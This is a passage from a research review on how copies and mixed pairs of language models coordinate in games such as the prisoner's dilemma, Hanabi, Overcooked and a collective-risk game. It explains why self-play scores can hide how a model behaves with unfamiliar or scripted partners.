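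Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove a more general version. Two copies choosing among *K* options differ with probability at most 1 − 1/*K*, which they reach when they choose every option with equal probability. With eight options the limit is 7/8, but the chance of a collision grows over repeated choices. If two copies have to divide eight targets in four steps, each taking one of the remaining targets at every step, the chance that they never collide is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%. The limit applies to any model at any temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is), as long as the copies receive the same input and choose independently. Matching has no such limit, since copies that always choose the same option match every time.

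Without randomness, identical players with identical information can't reach the best outcome. Copies can escape this limit if something distinguishes them. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes a method that needs one round of messages. Each copy generates a random string and broadcasts it, and a fixed rule for ordering the strings decides which copy takes which role.

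A role name can also lead copies to act differently, but only if the model uses it. Yuan and colleagues gave two instances of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B ten steps to collect eight targets without exchanging messages. In the competitive version, a target counted only if exactly one player chose it, while the cooperative version required both to choose it. Some prompts named one player Leader and the other Follower. At temperature zero, the pair never completed the competitive version, with or without these names. Neither name was tied to particular targets, so both copies went for the same target, collided, and then changed their minds in the same way.

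In the main experiment, at a higher temperature, copies given a standard reasoning prompt succeeded in 41% of competitive games and 97% of cooperative ones. When the prompt asked each copy to predict its partner's choice and respond to it, the competitive rate rose to 73% but the cooperative rate fell to 87%. Yuan and colleagues then had each copy work out whether the targets needed one player or two, and use its role name to find its own share of the work. The competitive rate rose to 99% and the cooperative rate to 100%. The model and the role names were the same throughout, so the low competitive score under the standard prompt didn't reflect a fixed inability to divide work.

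### Thirteen models without communication

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested coordination between copies in a wider range of games. The researchers told 13 models nothing about the other players except that they were running the same model. Eleven were open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the other two were Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. Each game lasted one round, with no communication. In the two-player games, each copy saw the payoffs and reported a probability for every action, so the researchers could calculate the average result exactly.

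The score compares the players' total payoff with a Nash equilibrium in which both use the same strategy. If a game has several of these, the comparison uses the one with the lowest total. Writing *a* for the total the copies achieved, *N* for the equilibrium total, *O* for the best possible total and *W* for the worst:

score = (*a* − *N*)/(*O* − *N*) if *a* is at least *N*, and (*a* − *N*)/(*N* − *W*) otherwise

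A score of 0 therefore means the copies did as well as the equilibrium, +1 means they did as well as possible, and −1 means they did as badly as possible.

Some small models did well in games that reward matching. Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in stag hunt and a two-player public goods game. Most models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma. Varying the number of available actions from two to ten made little difference. Larger open-weight models did not consistently beat smaller ones.

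The hardest games were those that reward players for choosing differently, which Sinishaw and colleagues call anti-coordination. Several open-weight models scored below −0.5. In the simplest game of this type, each player earns 1 point if their choices differ and nothing if they match. In equilibrium, both players choose at random and earn an average total of 1 point out of a possible 2. A score below −0.5 would then mean that the copies' choices differed less than 25% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice.

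GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in anti-coordination. To score that high in the simplest game, its copies would have to choose differently at least 93% of the time. Two copies that choose with the same probabilities can't differ more than half the time, so something must have distinguished them. It was most likely a player number, since the researchers queried the copies "as Players 1 and 2". But their discussion of the results says the copies had no player index to break the tie, and they don't print the prompt, so it isn't clear what each copy saw. Laying out the payoff table differently for each player could have had the same effect. The high score is good evidence that GPT-5.6 Luna can use a small difference between players, but not that its copies can divide roles when nothing distinguishes them.

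Battle of the sexes requires players to match, but it can also require them to divide roles. In one version, the players earn 3 and 2 points if both choose A, 2 and 3 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Two copies that both pick the first letter of the alphabet get the best total. But if each copy chooses between "my favourite" and "my partner's favourite", they match only when one picks its own favourite and the other picks its partner's. Two copies that always pick their own favourite score −1, and so do two that always pick their partner's. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88 in this type of game, which in this version would mean that its copies matched about 6% of the time. A model that always picks its own favourite would match every time with one that always picks its partner's.

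Results were much worse in games between two teams of two or three copies each. When each player had two actions, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B still beat the equilibrium in several games, but with three actions almost every score fell below zero. Gemma 4 e4B's score for coordination fell from 0.13 to −0.12. Sinishaw and colleagues conclude that success with one partner doesn't carry over to teams. That holds for the small models, but the researchers left the two strongest models out of the team games because of the cost.

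Every prompt in the study said that the other players were copies, so the scores can't show whether this information helped. Sinishaw and colleagues connect the good results in matching games with superrationality, the reasoning from similarity described in the previous section. But two copies could also match because they share a habit.

### Matching and differing with other models

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) separates answers given by habit from answers chosen strategically. In the study, 16 models and 301 people in the United States responded to twelve open-ended requests, such as naming a city or a colour. Some participants could give any valid answer. Others were rewarded for matching an unseen partner's answer, or for giving a different one. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

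| Players | Any valid answer | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Average over all pairs of models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The researchers call this similarity between players *monoculture*. Monoculture is primary when it appears without any incentive and strategic when players adjust it to suit the task. The models showed both kinds. For example, they answered 1 about 6% of the time when any positive number would do, but 79% of the time when they were trying to match each other.

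Copies succeeded 72% of the time when the aim was to match, compared with 52% for pairs drawn from the whole set. When the aim was to differ, copies did worse than those pairs, succeeding 73% of the time compared with 92%. Self-play therefore overstated how well the models matched with a typical partner and understated how well they differed.

Results varied widely between models. Copies of Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer 92% or 93% of the time whatever the task, so they apparently ignored the incentive. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 agreed 89% of the time when they could give any answer, but only 79% when they tried to match. Trying to predict a partner's answer can evidently lead copies away from one they would have shared anyway.

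The models' written reasoning usually included the right strategy for giving different answers, which is to pick something obscure, but two copies often produced the same obscure answer. When Ballestero and colleagues asked models to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies agreed only 12% of the time, compared with 26% for the same models in the original task. Raising the temperature also helped copies differ, but it made them worse at matching when that was the goal.

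Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy made very little difference. Agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points when they were trying to match and fell by 2 points when they were trying to differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, information about similarity could move some models from complete defection to complete cooperation. Knowing that a partner is a copy can give a model a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't determine which copy should take which role.

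Ballestero and colleagues give the example of two firms that use AI agents to screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each agent can concentrate on CVs or on letters, which are equally informative. If one agent concentrates on CVs and the other on letters, 73% of the people each firm hires are highly productive. If both concentrate on the same type of document, they make the same mistakes, and the figure falls to 69%.

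### The lever game

The models in these experiments didn't learn from playing each other. When two players do train together, they can develop a *convention*, an arbitrary way of coordinating that works only with partners who follow it. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with ten levers. Two players each pull one lever without communicating. If they pull the same lever, both receive its value, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

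Two players who train together soon settle on one of the 1-point levers and score 1 every time. Another pair, training separately, also scores 1, but probably with a different lever. If a player from one pair then plays with a player from the other, the chance that they learned the same lever is one in nine, so they score about 0.11 on average. This problem can't be detected from either pair's self-play score.

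The 0.9 lever is the better choice for strangers because it is the only one that stands out. Two players who each look for a choice that a stranger could also identify will both pull it and score 0.9, although a player who pulls it gets nothing if the partner pulls a 1-point lever. Ordinary self-play training doesn't favor it, because a pair that trains together can always earn more by settling on the same 1-point lever.

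Hu and colleagues designed a training method called *other-play* to find such choices. It takes a list of the game's symmetries, which are ways of swapping labels without changing the game. Here, the nine 1-point levers can be swapped with each other but not with the 0.9 lever. During training, the method shuffles the labels of the nine equal levers separately for each player in every round and leaves the 0.9 lever's label fixed. Two players who always pull "lever 3" therefore pull the same lever only one time in nine.

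If both players pull the 0.9 lever with probability *r* and otherwise pull one of the nine others, their average score under this training is

0.9*r*² + (1 − *r*)²/9

This is 0.11 when *r* is 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 when *r* is 1. In the experiment, agents trained this way pulled the 0.9 lever and scored 0.9 with partners from other training runs too. More generally, ordinary self-play training optimizes a strategy for a partner that has learned the same labels, while other-play optimizes it for a partner that may have learned different ones.

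The same thing happens in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints and try to play the cards in order, scoring at most 25 points. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods. Other-play here meant shuffling the five colours. Two of the methods also trained agents to predict whether each of their cards was playable.

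| Training method | With its training partner | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods score about equally well in self-play. With agents from other training runs, their scores range from almost nothing to nearly as high as with the original partner. In one mismatch, an agent gave a colour hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, and the partner took it as an instruction to play the second. Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play with two of the agents. The players averaged 15.75 points with the one trained by other-play and 9.15 with the one trained by ordinary self-play.

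Other-play doesn't remove every arbitrary choice. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives a counterexample in which two players choose levers twice and see each other's first choice. If they match in the first round, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. Either rule works perfectly if both players use it, and stays the same however the levers are relabelled. But a player who repeats will fail to coordinate with a partner who switches, and other-play doesn't favour either rule.

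### Different ideas of a fair split

In the lever game, the players don't care which lever they agree on. Coordination is harder when they prefer different outcomes. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied this problem with an unequal version of battle of the sexes, in which the players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert.

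| | Partner chooses Bach | Partner chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Going to either concert together is a Nash equilibrium, and there is a reasonable argument for each. Bach gives the higher total, 5 points instead of 4. Stravinsky gives both players the same score, and the worse-off player gets more than under Bach. The players could also toss a coin that both can see, which gives them 3 and 1.5 points on average. This maximises the product of their payoffs, a standard that John Nash proposed for bargaining. Stastny and colleagues call it *normative disagreement* when players follow different principles of this kind.

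Two agents that train together normally settle on one principle, and nobody notices that there was a choice. The researchers tested separately trained agents using two learning methods that had produced cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One method takes account of how the partner learns, and the other is a form of tit-for-tat that pursues a definition of joint welfare chosen by the designer. In the prisoner's dilemma and a similar game about collecting coins, separately trained agents generally cooperated with each other because there was only one sensible way to do so. In the unequal games, they did somewhat worse with partners from other runs that pursued the same definition of welfare, and much worse with partners that pursued a different one.

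The failure can occur even when neither agent is selfish. In the concert game, neither player can gain from a mismatch. In an unequal version of the coin game, the tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook a partner's attempt at a fairer split for defection and punished it. Two agents that were each cooperative by their own standard could still end up in a conflict that neither had with its training partner.

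Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a set of acceptable principles instead of one. An agent that notices its partner following a different principle from the set chooses again at random, and punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. This worked well whenever the two agents' sets overlapped, but it made flexible agents easy to exploit, because an agent that accepts either of two principles ends up following its partner's favourite if the partner accepts nothing else. They argue that this trade-off is fundamental, since the flexibility that prevents a breakdown also benefits a partner that won't compromise.

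Players in CT-Bench face a similar problem when they agree on the price of a chip, since a wide range of prices can leave both better off than no deal. Two copies of a model may share an idea of which of these prices are reasonable, while two different models might not. In that case, a high rate of agreement in self-play would not carry over to games between different models.

### Language models with unfamiliar partners

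The agents of 2020 and 2021 learned each game from scratch, so they had nothing in common except the rules. Language models have all learned from human writing, which could give them shared conventions before they start playing. Recent experiments have produced conflicting results on how much this helps.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested it with a small signalling game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Both gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal without losing points by turning a light on or leaving it off, but the two haven't agreed what the light means. She can also give up 5 points to remove a wall, so that Bob sees the animal himself and the pair is sure of a net 5 points. If Bob is equally likely to read the light either way, signalling earns an average of zero, so Alice should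 remove the wall.

Many of the models signalled even though the prompt told them to aim for good results with other partners. Gemini 3 Pro noted that any code was arbitrary, but still found reasons to use "on" for cat, which worked with its own copy. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "on" for dog the natural convention. When models wrote a program for the game instead of choosing each move, some ordered the animals alphabetically and put "on" before "off", which matches cat with "on" and dog with "off". Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which gives the opposite code. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

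Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy made coordination worse. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. It turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. The models behaved as though a copy would share their sense of what was natural, but their own sense of it was inconsistent.

A short written principle helped. When Hayler and colleagues told the models to avoid any action that relied on a convention that could just as well be reversed, the models consistently removed the wall. But the principle can also make players too cautious. In games where partners could form a convention as they played, it led them to keep choosing the safe option.

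Results from Hanabi are more encouraging. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026), teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3 points, teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9, and teams with one Grok-3-mini and one to four copies of o4-mini scored in between. Scores did not collapse as they did when Hu and colleagues mixed separately trained agents. Ramesh and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because they tested only one pair of models. Both models also scored well below the 24 points that specialised agents reach with their own partners, so they may have had fewer elaborate conventions that could conflict.

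*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. The researchers gave each model up to two hours to write a program to play a cooperative game and improve it through test games. The model could test the program only against copies of itself or partners it had written, but they told it to prepare for programs written independently by others. To make shared quirks less likely, the researchers worded the prompt differently in every run.

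One of the games was Overcooked V2, in which two cooks share a kitchen. Across six kitchens, agents from ordinary self-play training averaged between 145 and 195 points with their training partners, but between −81 and 40 with partners from other runs. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra averaged between 138 and 214 points with their own copies and between 137 and 211 with programs from other runs. Programs by different models also worked well together, especially those by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Some programs still did worse with unfamiliar partners. In one kitchen, those by Claude Opus 5 averaged 209 points with their own copies but 120 with programs from other runs.

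Chirra and colleagues' Hanabi results show that the choice of partner matters even in cross-play. They took several kinds of player and tested each with partners from other runs of the same method, and with a bot that follows a published set of human conventions.

| Player | With its own copy | With other runs of the same method | With the convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained with extra randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 4.41 |
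| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 14.87 |
| The same, given the bot's conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.97 |

The neural network in the top row scored almost the same with networks from other training runs as with its own copy, so it had apparently solved the problem that Hu and colleagues found. But it did very badly with the convention bot, because its training method led every run to compatible habits that differed from the bot's. The programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower than the network when playing with their own kind, but more than three times as high as it did with the bot, even without a description of the bot's conventions.

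These results are much better than Hayler and colleagues', but Chirra and colleagues used newer models and let them test and revise their programs, while Hayler and colleagues' models wrote theirs in a single attempt. Newer models alone may not explain the difference, since GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2 in the cat and dog game. Familiarity with the games could also have helped, but GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens, and the programs also did well in two new kitchens the researchers designed.

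When Chirra and colleagues asked models to maximise their self-play score instead of preparing for unfamiliar partners, the more capable models wrote programs that scored higher with their copies and showed a larger gap between that score and their score with programs from other runs. Depending on the prompt, a capable model can write a program that suits many partners or one that suits only its copy. A high self-play score isn't enough to tell which kind it has written.

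Hanabi, Overcooked and the cat and dog game are all common-interest games, in which every player receives the same score. No player can gain by giving a misleading hint or has a reason to insist on one of several equally good conventions. The results therefore don't show whether the same models would agree on a split when each prefers a different one. Chirra and colleagues' method could test this with little change, by having models write programs for the Bach and Stravinsky game without telling them which player they will be paired with or what that player considers fair.

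## What self-play results cannot show about an agent

When two copies of a model cooperate in every game, their results may not show which rule they follow. For example, they may reward cooperation and punish defection, or they may cooperate whatever happens. In games with unequal positions, a self-play score also combines the model's skill in the stronger position with its skill in the weaker one, so the two cannot be separated from the score alone. A large experiment from 2026 illustrates how much self-play can fail to show about a model.

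### Strategies that look alike

The first section compared tit-for-tat with a program that always cooperates. The table below adds GRIM, which defects in every round after its partner's first defection. Each cell gives the strategy's total over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma used throughout this report, followed by its partner's total.

| Strategy | With its own copy | With a partner that always defects | With a partner that defects only in round one |
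|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 20, 20 | 0, 30 | 18, 21 |
| Tit-for-tat | 20, 20 | 9, 12 | 19, 19 |
| GRIM | 20, 20 | 9, 12 | 27, 3 |

The unconditional cooperator, tit-for-tat and GRIM each earn 20 points with a copy, because neither player ever defects. Playing against a constant defector distinguishes the unconditional cooperator from the other two, but tit-for-tat and GRIM both cooperate once and then defect nine times. They behave differently if the partner defects in the first round and cooperates afterwards. Tit-for-tat defects once in reply and then returns to cooperating. GRIM never forgives the first defection and defects for the remaining nine rounds, so it earns 27 points, more than either of the other strategies would, and the partner earns 3.

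A strategy for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma specifies a move for each of the 349,525 possible records of earlier moves. Two copies of a strategy without randomness encounter only ten of these records, however many games they play. Because the copies make the same move in every round, one never cooperates while the other defects, so their games provide no evidence of how the strategy would react to that outcome.

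Language models choose partly at random, so their copies may occasionally slip. Suppose one copy defects by accident in round three. Unconditional cooperators keep cooperating, tit-for-tat copies start taking turns to defect, and GRIM copies both defect from round five onwards. A slip can therefore help distinguish these strategies. But the more reliably a model cooperates with its copies, the fewer slips there are to observe, so its self-play record provides less evidence of how it treats a partner who defects. An experimenter can get this evidence by overriding one copy's move, which in effect gives the other copy a different partner for one round.

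Economists have a similar problem with people. Romero and Rosokha (2023) distinguish two approaches. Researchers can ask people for their strategies directly, as Selten did in 1967, or infer the strategies from people's choices. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used the first approach to check the second. Most of the strategies their participants gave were always defecting, tit-for-tat or GRIM, and statistical methods could recover strategies fairly well from round-by-round choices. Their earlier discussion paper, *Strategy choice in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, also reported that asking people to design a strategy had a negligible effect on their behavior. But those participants played against people with a mixture of strategies, and self-play lacks that variety.

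Observers may also assume things about an agent that its games don't show. In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data in a Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, people studied records of games and tried to identify the strategies behind them. When a record fitted several strategies equally well, they tended to infer one that punishes defection. Someone who watches two copies cooperate might likewise assume that they would punish defection, even though the games never tested this.

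Scripted partners, which follow a fixed rule chosen by the experimenter, can directly test whether an agent's cooperation depends on what its partner does. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports how 25 models played the prisoner's dilemma against 13 such rules. Anthropic's frontier models always cooperated with a partner that always cooperated and cooperated much less with one that always defected, so their cooperation was conditional. Some other models rarely cooperated with any partner.

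### The two-seat problem

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a model's strategy is a single number, its probability of cooperating. If two models treat strangers the same way they treat copies of themselves, an experimenter who has measured this number for each in self-play can predict how they will do together. One number is not enough when the players' positions are unequal, because a model then needs one strategy as the stronger player and another as the weaker one, and the second can't be inferred from the first.

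Suppose Red's payoff is *a*(*i*) + *b*(*j*), where model *i* plays Red and model *j* plays Blue. The first term measures how well model *i* does as Red, and the second measures how much Red gains from having model *j* as its partner. Self-play puts the same model in both seats, so it measures only the sum *a*(*i*) + *b*(*i*). Suppose model X has *a* = 60 and *b* = 10, while model Y has *a* = 40 and *b* = 30. Red's payoff in self-play is then 70 for both models, even though they differ in both terms.

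| Red's payoff | X plays Blue | Y plays Blue |
|---|---|---|
| X plays Red | 70 | 90 |
| Y plays Red | 50 | 70 |

As Red, X earns 20 points more than Y against either partner, but each model earns 70 against its own copy, so they look equally good in self-play. X bargains hard in both seats, while Y is soft in both. When X plays itself, its hard bargaining as Blue cancels the advantage it gets from bargaining hard as Red.

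With six models, self-play gives six results, but there are 36 ways to fill the two seats. If the simple formula holds, 11 pairings are enough to predict the rest. In six of them, each model plays Red once against the same Blue. In the other five, the models that haven't yet played Blue do so against the same Red. If a model's success depends on its particular partner, as it may well in a negotiation, the experimenter needs to run all 36.

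Several results from CT-Bench's asymmetric boards, where only Red can finish alone, are ambiguous because the same model plays both sides. When copies negotiated points contracts there, only one player received any points in 39% of cases. For the two Qwen models, the figure was 74%. These models may drive a hard bargain as Red or give in easily as Blue. When Red presented an offer as final, its average net gain was 7.4 points, but Blue was always a copy of the same model, and a different model might have refused.

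The finding that coded contracts helped Blue but not Red is also ambiguous. The models may bargain well from a weak position, badly from a strong one, or some of both.

Wyse and colleagues list the restriction to identical pairs as a limitation of their study. They tried a few pairings of different models, but only on the mutually dependent boards, where neither player can finish alone. An experimenter could separate the effects of the two seats by running GPT-4.1 as Red and Haiku-4.5 as Blue on the asymmetric boards, then swapping them and comparing both results with each model's self-play.

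### A game about a shared disaster

Self-play can also mislead when every seat is the same. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* with five models in 3,950 games. They used a collective-risk game, which researchers designed to study cooperation on climate change.

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool, and everyone then sees what each player gave. If the pool reaches 120 by the end, players keep whatever they didn't contribute. If it falls short, a single lottery decides the fate of the whole group: with probability *p* all six lose everything they have left, and otherwise they keep it. Contributions are never refunded. A player who contributes *x* units in total can therefore expect

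- 40 − *x* if the group reaches the target
- (1 − *p*)(40 − *x*) if it doesn't

A *fair share* is a sixth of the target, or 20 units, which a player can contribute by giving 2 in every round. If everyone does this, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each expects 40(1 − *p*). These payoffs are equal when *p* is ½. If *p* is lower, the group's average payoff is highest when nobody contributes, and if *p* is higher, it is highest when the group reaches the target exactly.

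Huynh and colleagues also work out the Nash equilibria for any *p* below 1. Contributing nothing is always one of them, because a single player can add at most 40 units and can't reach the target alone. The only others are those in which the pool reaches exactly 120 and no player gives more than 40*p*. The reasoning goes through the three possible outcomes:

- If the pool falls short, anyone who gave something would have done better to give nothing.
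- If it ends above 120, somebody could have given 2 units less without harm.
- If it ends at exactly 120, a player's best alternative is to give nothing and take the risk, which earns 40(1 − *p*). Staying is at least as good if 40 − *x* is no smaller than that, so *x* can be at most 40*p*.

Six contributions that add up to 120 average 20 each, so the last condition can hold only when *p* is at least ½. At low risk, paying for the target is therefore in neither a player's own interest nor the group's. At high risk, everyone paying the fair share is both an equilibrium and the best result for the group.

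A contribution can only reduce the giver's own payoff if *p* is zero, so there is no disaster to prevent, or if the pool has already reached 120 or can no longer reach it. Neither caution nor generosity explains such a contribution, since it protects nobody. These situations are therefore good tests of whether a model is responding to the game or following a habit.

### What six copies did

Huynh and colleagues first filled all six seats with copies of one model and ran ten games at each of eleven risk levels from 0 to 100%. The next table shows the average number of units each copy contributed at three of those levels. The last two columns cover all eleven levels. "Payoff lost" is the share of the best achievable average payoff that the copies failed to earn.

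| Model | No risk | 10% risk | 90% risk | Games reaching the target | Payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 98% | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100% | 80% |
| *Best for the group* | *0* | *0* | *20* | | |

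Every model except Grok 4.20 gave about the fair share at every positive level of risk. Their average contributions above and below the pivot differed by at most 0.2 units, whereas under the best policy they would jump by 20. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when there was no risk. In the original human experiment with the same rules, by contrast, groups reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

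A strong dislike of risk could explain part of this. At 10% risk, giving nothing offers a 90% chance of 40 units, worth 36 on average, but a cautious player might still prefer a certain 20. Economists measure this caution with a coefficient, γ, that is zero for a player who cares only about the average. Under the standard formula, a player prefers the certain 20 when

γ ≥ 1 − log₂(1/(1 − *p*))

At 10% risk, this requires a γ of about 0.85. A player with a γ of 1 or more avoids any chance of ending up with nothing, so it would prefer to pay at every positive risk, and would behave much like GPT-5.6 Luna. But at zero risk, the player is choosing between a certain 20 and a certain 40, and would take the 40 however cautious it was.

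The share of games that reach the target doesn't show how much each copy kept or why a group failed. Gemini and Grok succeeded in every game, but Gemini's copies kept an average of 20 units and Grok's kept 5. Grok's groups usually reached 120 around round seven, and each copy then contributed another 13 units unnecessarily. Qwen3-235B's copies gave 2 units in almost every round until the last, when 95% of them gave nothing. The group then fell just short, so its contributions gave it no protection. If every copy had instead repeated its previous move, all 110 of Qwen's games would have succeeded.

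GPT-5.6 Luna's failures in self-play come from copies relying on each other to contribute. Across all its games with the original prompt, it gave nothing in the last round in only 2% of cases where its usual 2 units were essential, but in 53% of cases where the other players' usual contributions would be enough. Giving nothing in the second situation is sensible for one player but harmful when six identical players do it. Of the self-play groups that entered the last round on schedule, with exactly 108 units, 92% reached the target. Only 27% of the groups ahead of schedule did, because too many copies left the last contribution to others. This is another case of copies struggling to divide roles, and GPT-5.6 Luna might do better with partners that always contribute.

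### What a selfish goal changed

The original prompt mentions the equal split twice and contains loaded words such as "must", "disaster" and "climate account", but it does not specify the player's goal. A model that contributes at zero risk might be following what it takes to be an instruction. Huynh and colleagues tested this by first replacing the loaded words with neutral ones, then adding that the player cared only about its own final cash payoff. The figures are again average contributions per copy.

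| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, neutral words | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

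Neutral wording made little difference, but stating the goal removed nearly all of Gemini's and Claude Haiku's contributions at zero risk. Evidently, both could work out that contributing was pointless, but they needed to be told that their own payoff was what counted. At 10% risk, they contributed the fair share again. Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution at low risk to the fair share at high risk. Qwen moved in the same direction but never reached the target with this prompt, and Grok kept overpaying. Huynh and colleagues tried only one wording of the goal, and only in self-play. They didn't test a stated group goal, so it isn't clear whether the selfish content mattered or whether any clear objective would have had a similar effect.

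Deleting the two mentions of an equal split raised some models' contributions and reduced none, so those mentions weren't what made the models contribute. Qwen's average contribution at the two tested extremes of risk rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units. Its groups reached the target in every game instead of none, but each copy's average payoff fell by about half, from 10.8 to 5.2. An evaluation that reported only the success rate would have shown a large improvement and missed the drop in payoff.

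Some of the models' habits also depended on phrasing. One rewording of the prompt, which changed none of the rules, cut Grok's average contribution from 35.1 to 20.6. The share of Qwen's copies that gave nothing in the last round ranged from 41% to 100% across prompts. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in the prisoner's dilemma, the larger models cooperated with their copies at or near 100% of the time, whatever the payoffs, when the actions were labeled "Cooperate" and "Defect". With the labels "Circle" and "Square", all four models in the study played an unstable mixture of the two actions. A high rate of cooperation between copies can therefore reflect a response to a familiar word.

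### Correct answers and unchanged play

The models may have kept paying because they couldn't work out when it was worthwhile. To check, Huynh and colleagues reran some of the games and asked one copy questions in separate calls, so that the answers never entered the game. All five models answered every question about the rules correctly, but these questions only required finding numbers in the prompt.

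In a harder question, the models had to compare two plans by their average payoff. In one plan, the player gives 2 units every round, the group reaches the target and the player keeps 20. In the other, the player gives nothing, the group misses the target and the player keeps 40 unless a disaster occurs. Claude Haiku answered correctly every time, Gemini 99% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84% of the time. At 10% risk, these three almost always said that giving nothing had the higher average payoff, and at 90% they mostly chose giving 2 units. Yet the copies that gave these answers contributed an average of 20.1 units at 10% risk and 20.3 at 90%.

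Qwen showed the opposite mismatch between answers and actions. Its answer at every level of risk was that giving nothing would earn more, yet the copy that gave this answer contributed 18 units in every game.

The gap doesn't prove that a model knew the best move and ignored it. When questioned, the model is given two plans and their results, but in the game it has to think of the alternatives and predict what the others will do. A very cautious player could also agree that giving nothing earns more on average and still prefer to give. The result does suggest that asking a model about its strategy is a weaker substitute for testing it with varied partners. Asking works reasonably well with people, but a language model may describe a calculation that it makes when questioned and doesn't use when it plays.

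### Five scripted partners

Next, Huynh and colleagues put one copy of each model in a group with five scripted partners, without telling the model that they were scripted. In some games the partners always gave 0, in others always 2 and in others always 4. A fourth kind of partner gave 2 in the first round and then the allowed amount closest to the group's recent average. These partners also always gave 2, because one model's choice can't shift the average enough to change what they give.

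The model's best response is to give nothing if its partners always give 0, because the target is out of reach, or if they always give 4, because they will meet the target by themselves. If the partners give 2, the model should give nothing below the pivot, but above the pivot it should give exactly 20 units. At the pivot, either choice is equally good.

The fair share, which was the models' usual choice, was an optimal choice in 300 of the 1,000 games. The models played optimally in 186 of those 300 games (62%) and in none of the other 700.

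The table compares contributions with copies and with scripted partners, averaged over the same five levels of risk.

| Model | With five copies | Partners always give 0 | Partners always give 2 | Partners always give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 13.9 | 20.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 8.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.5 | 29.9 | 18.1 | 20.4 |
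| Grok 4.20 | 34.2 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 32.9 |

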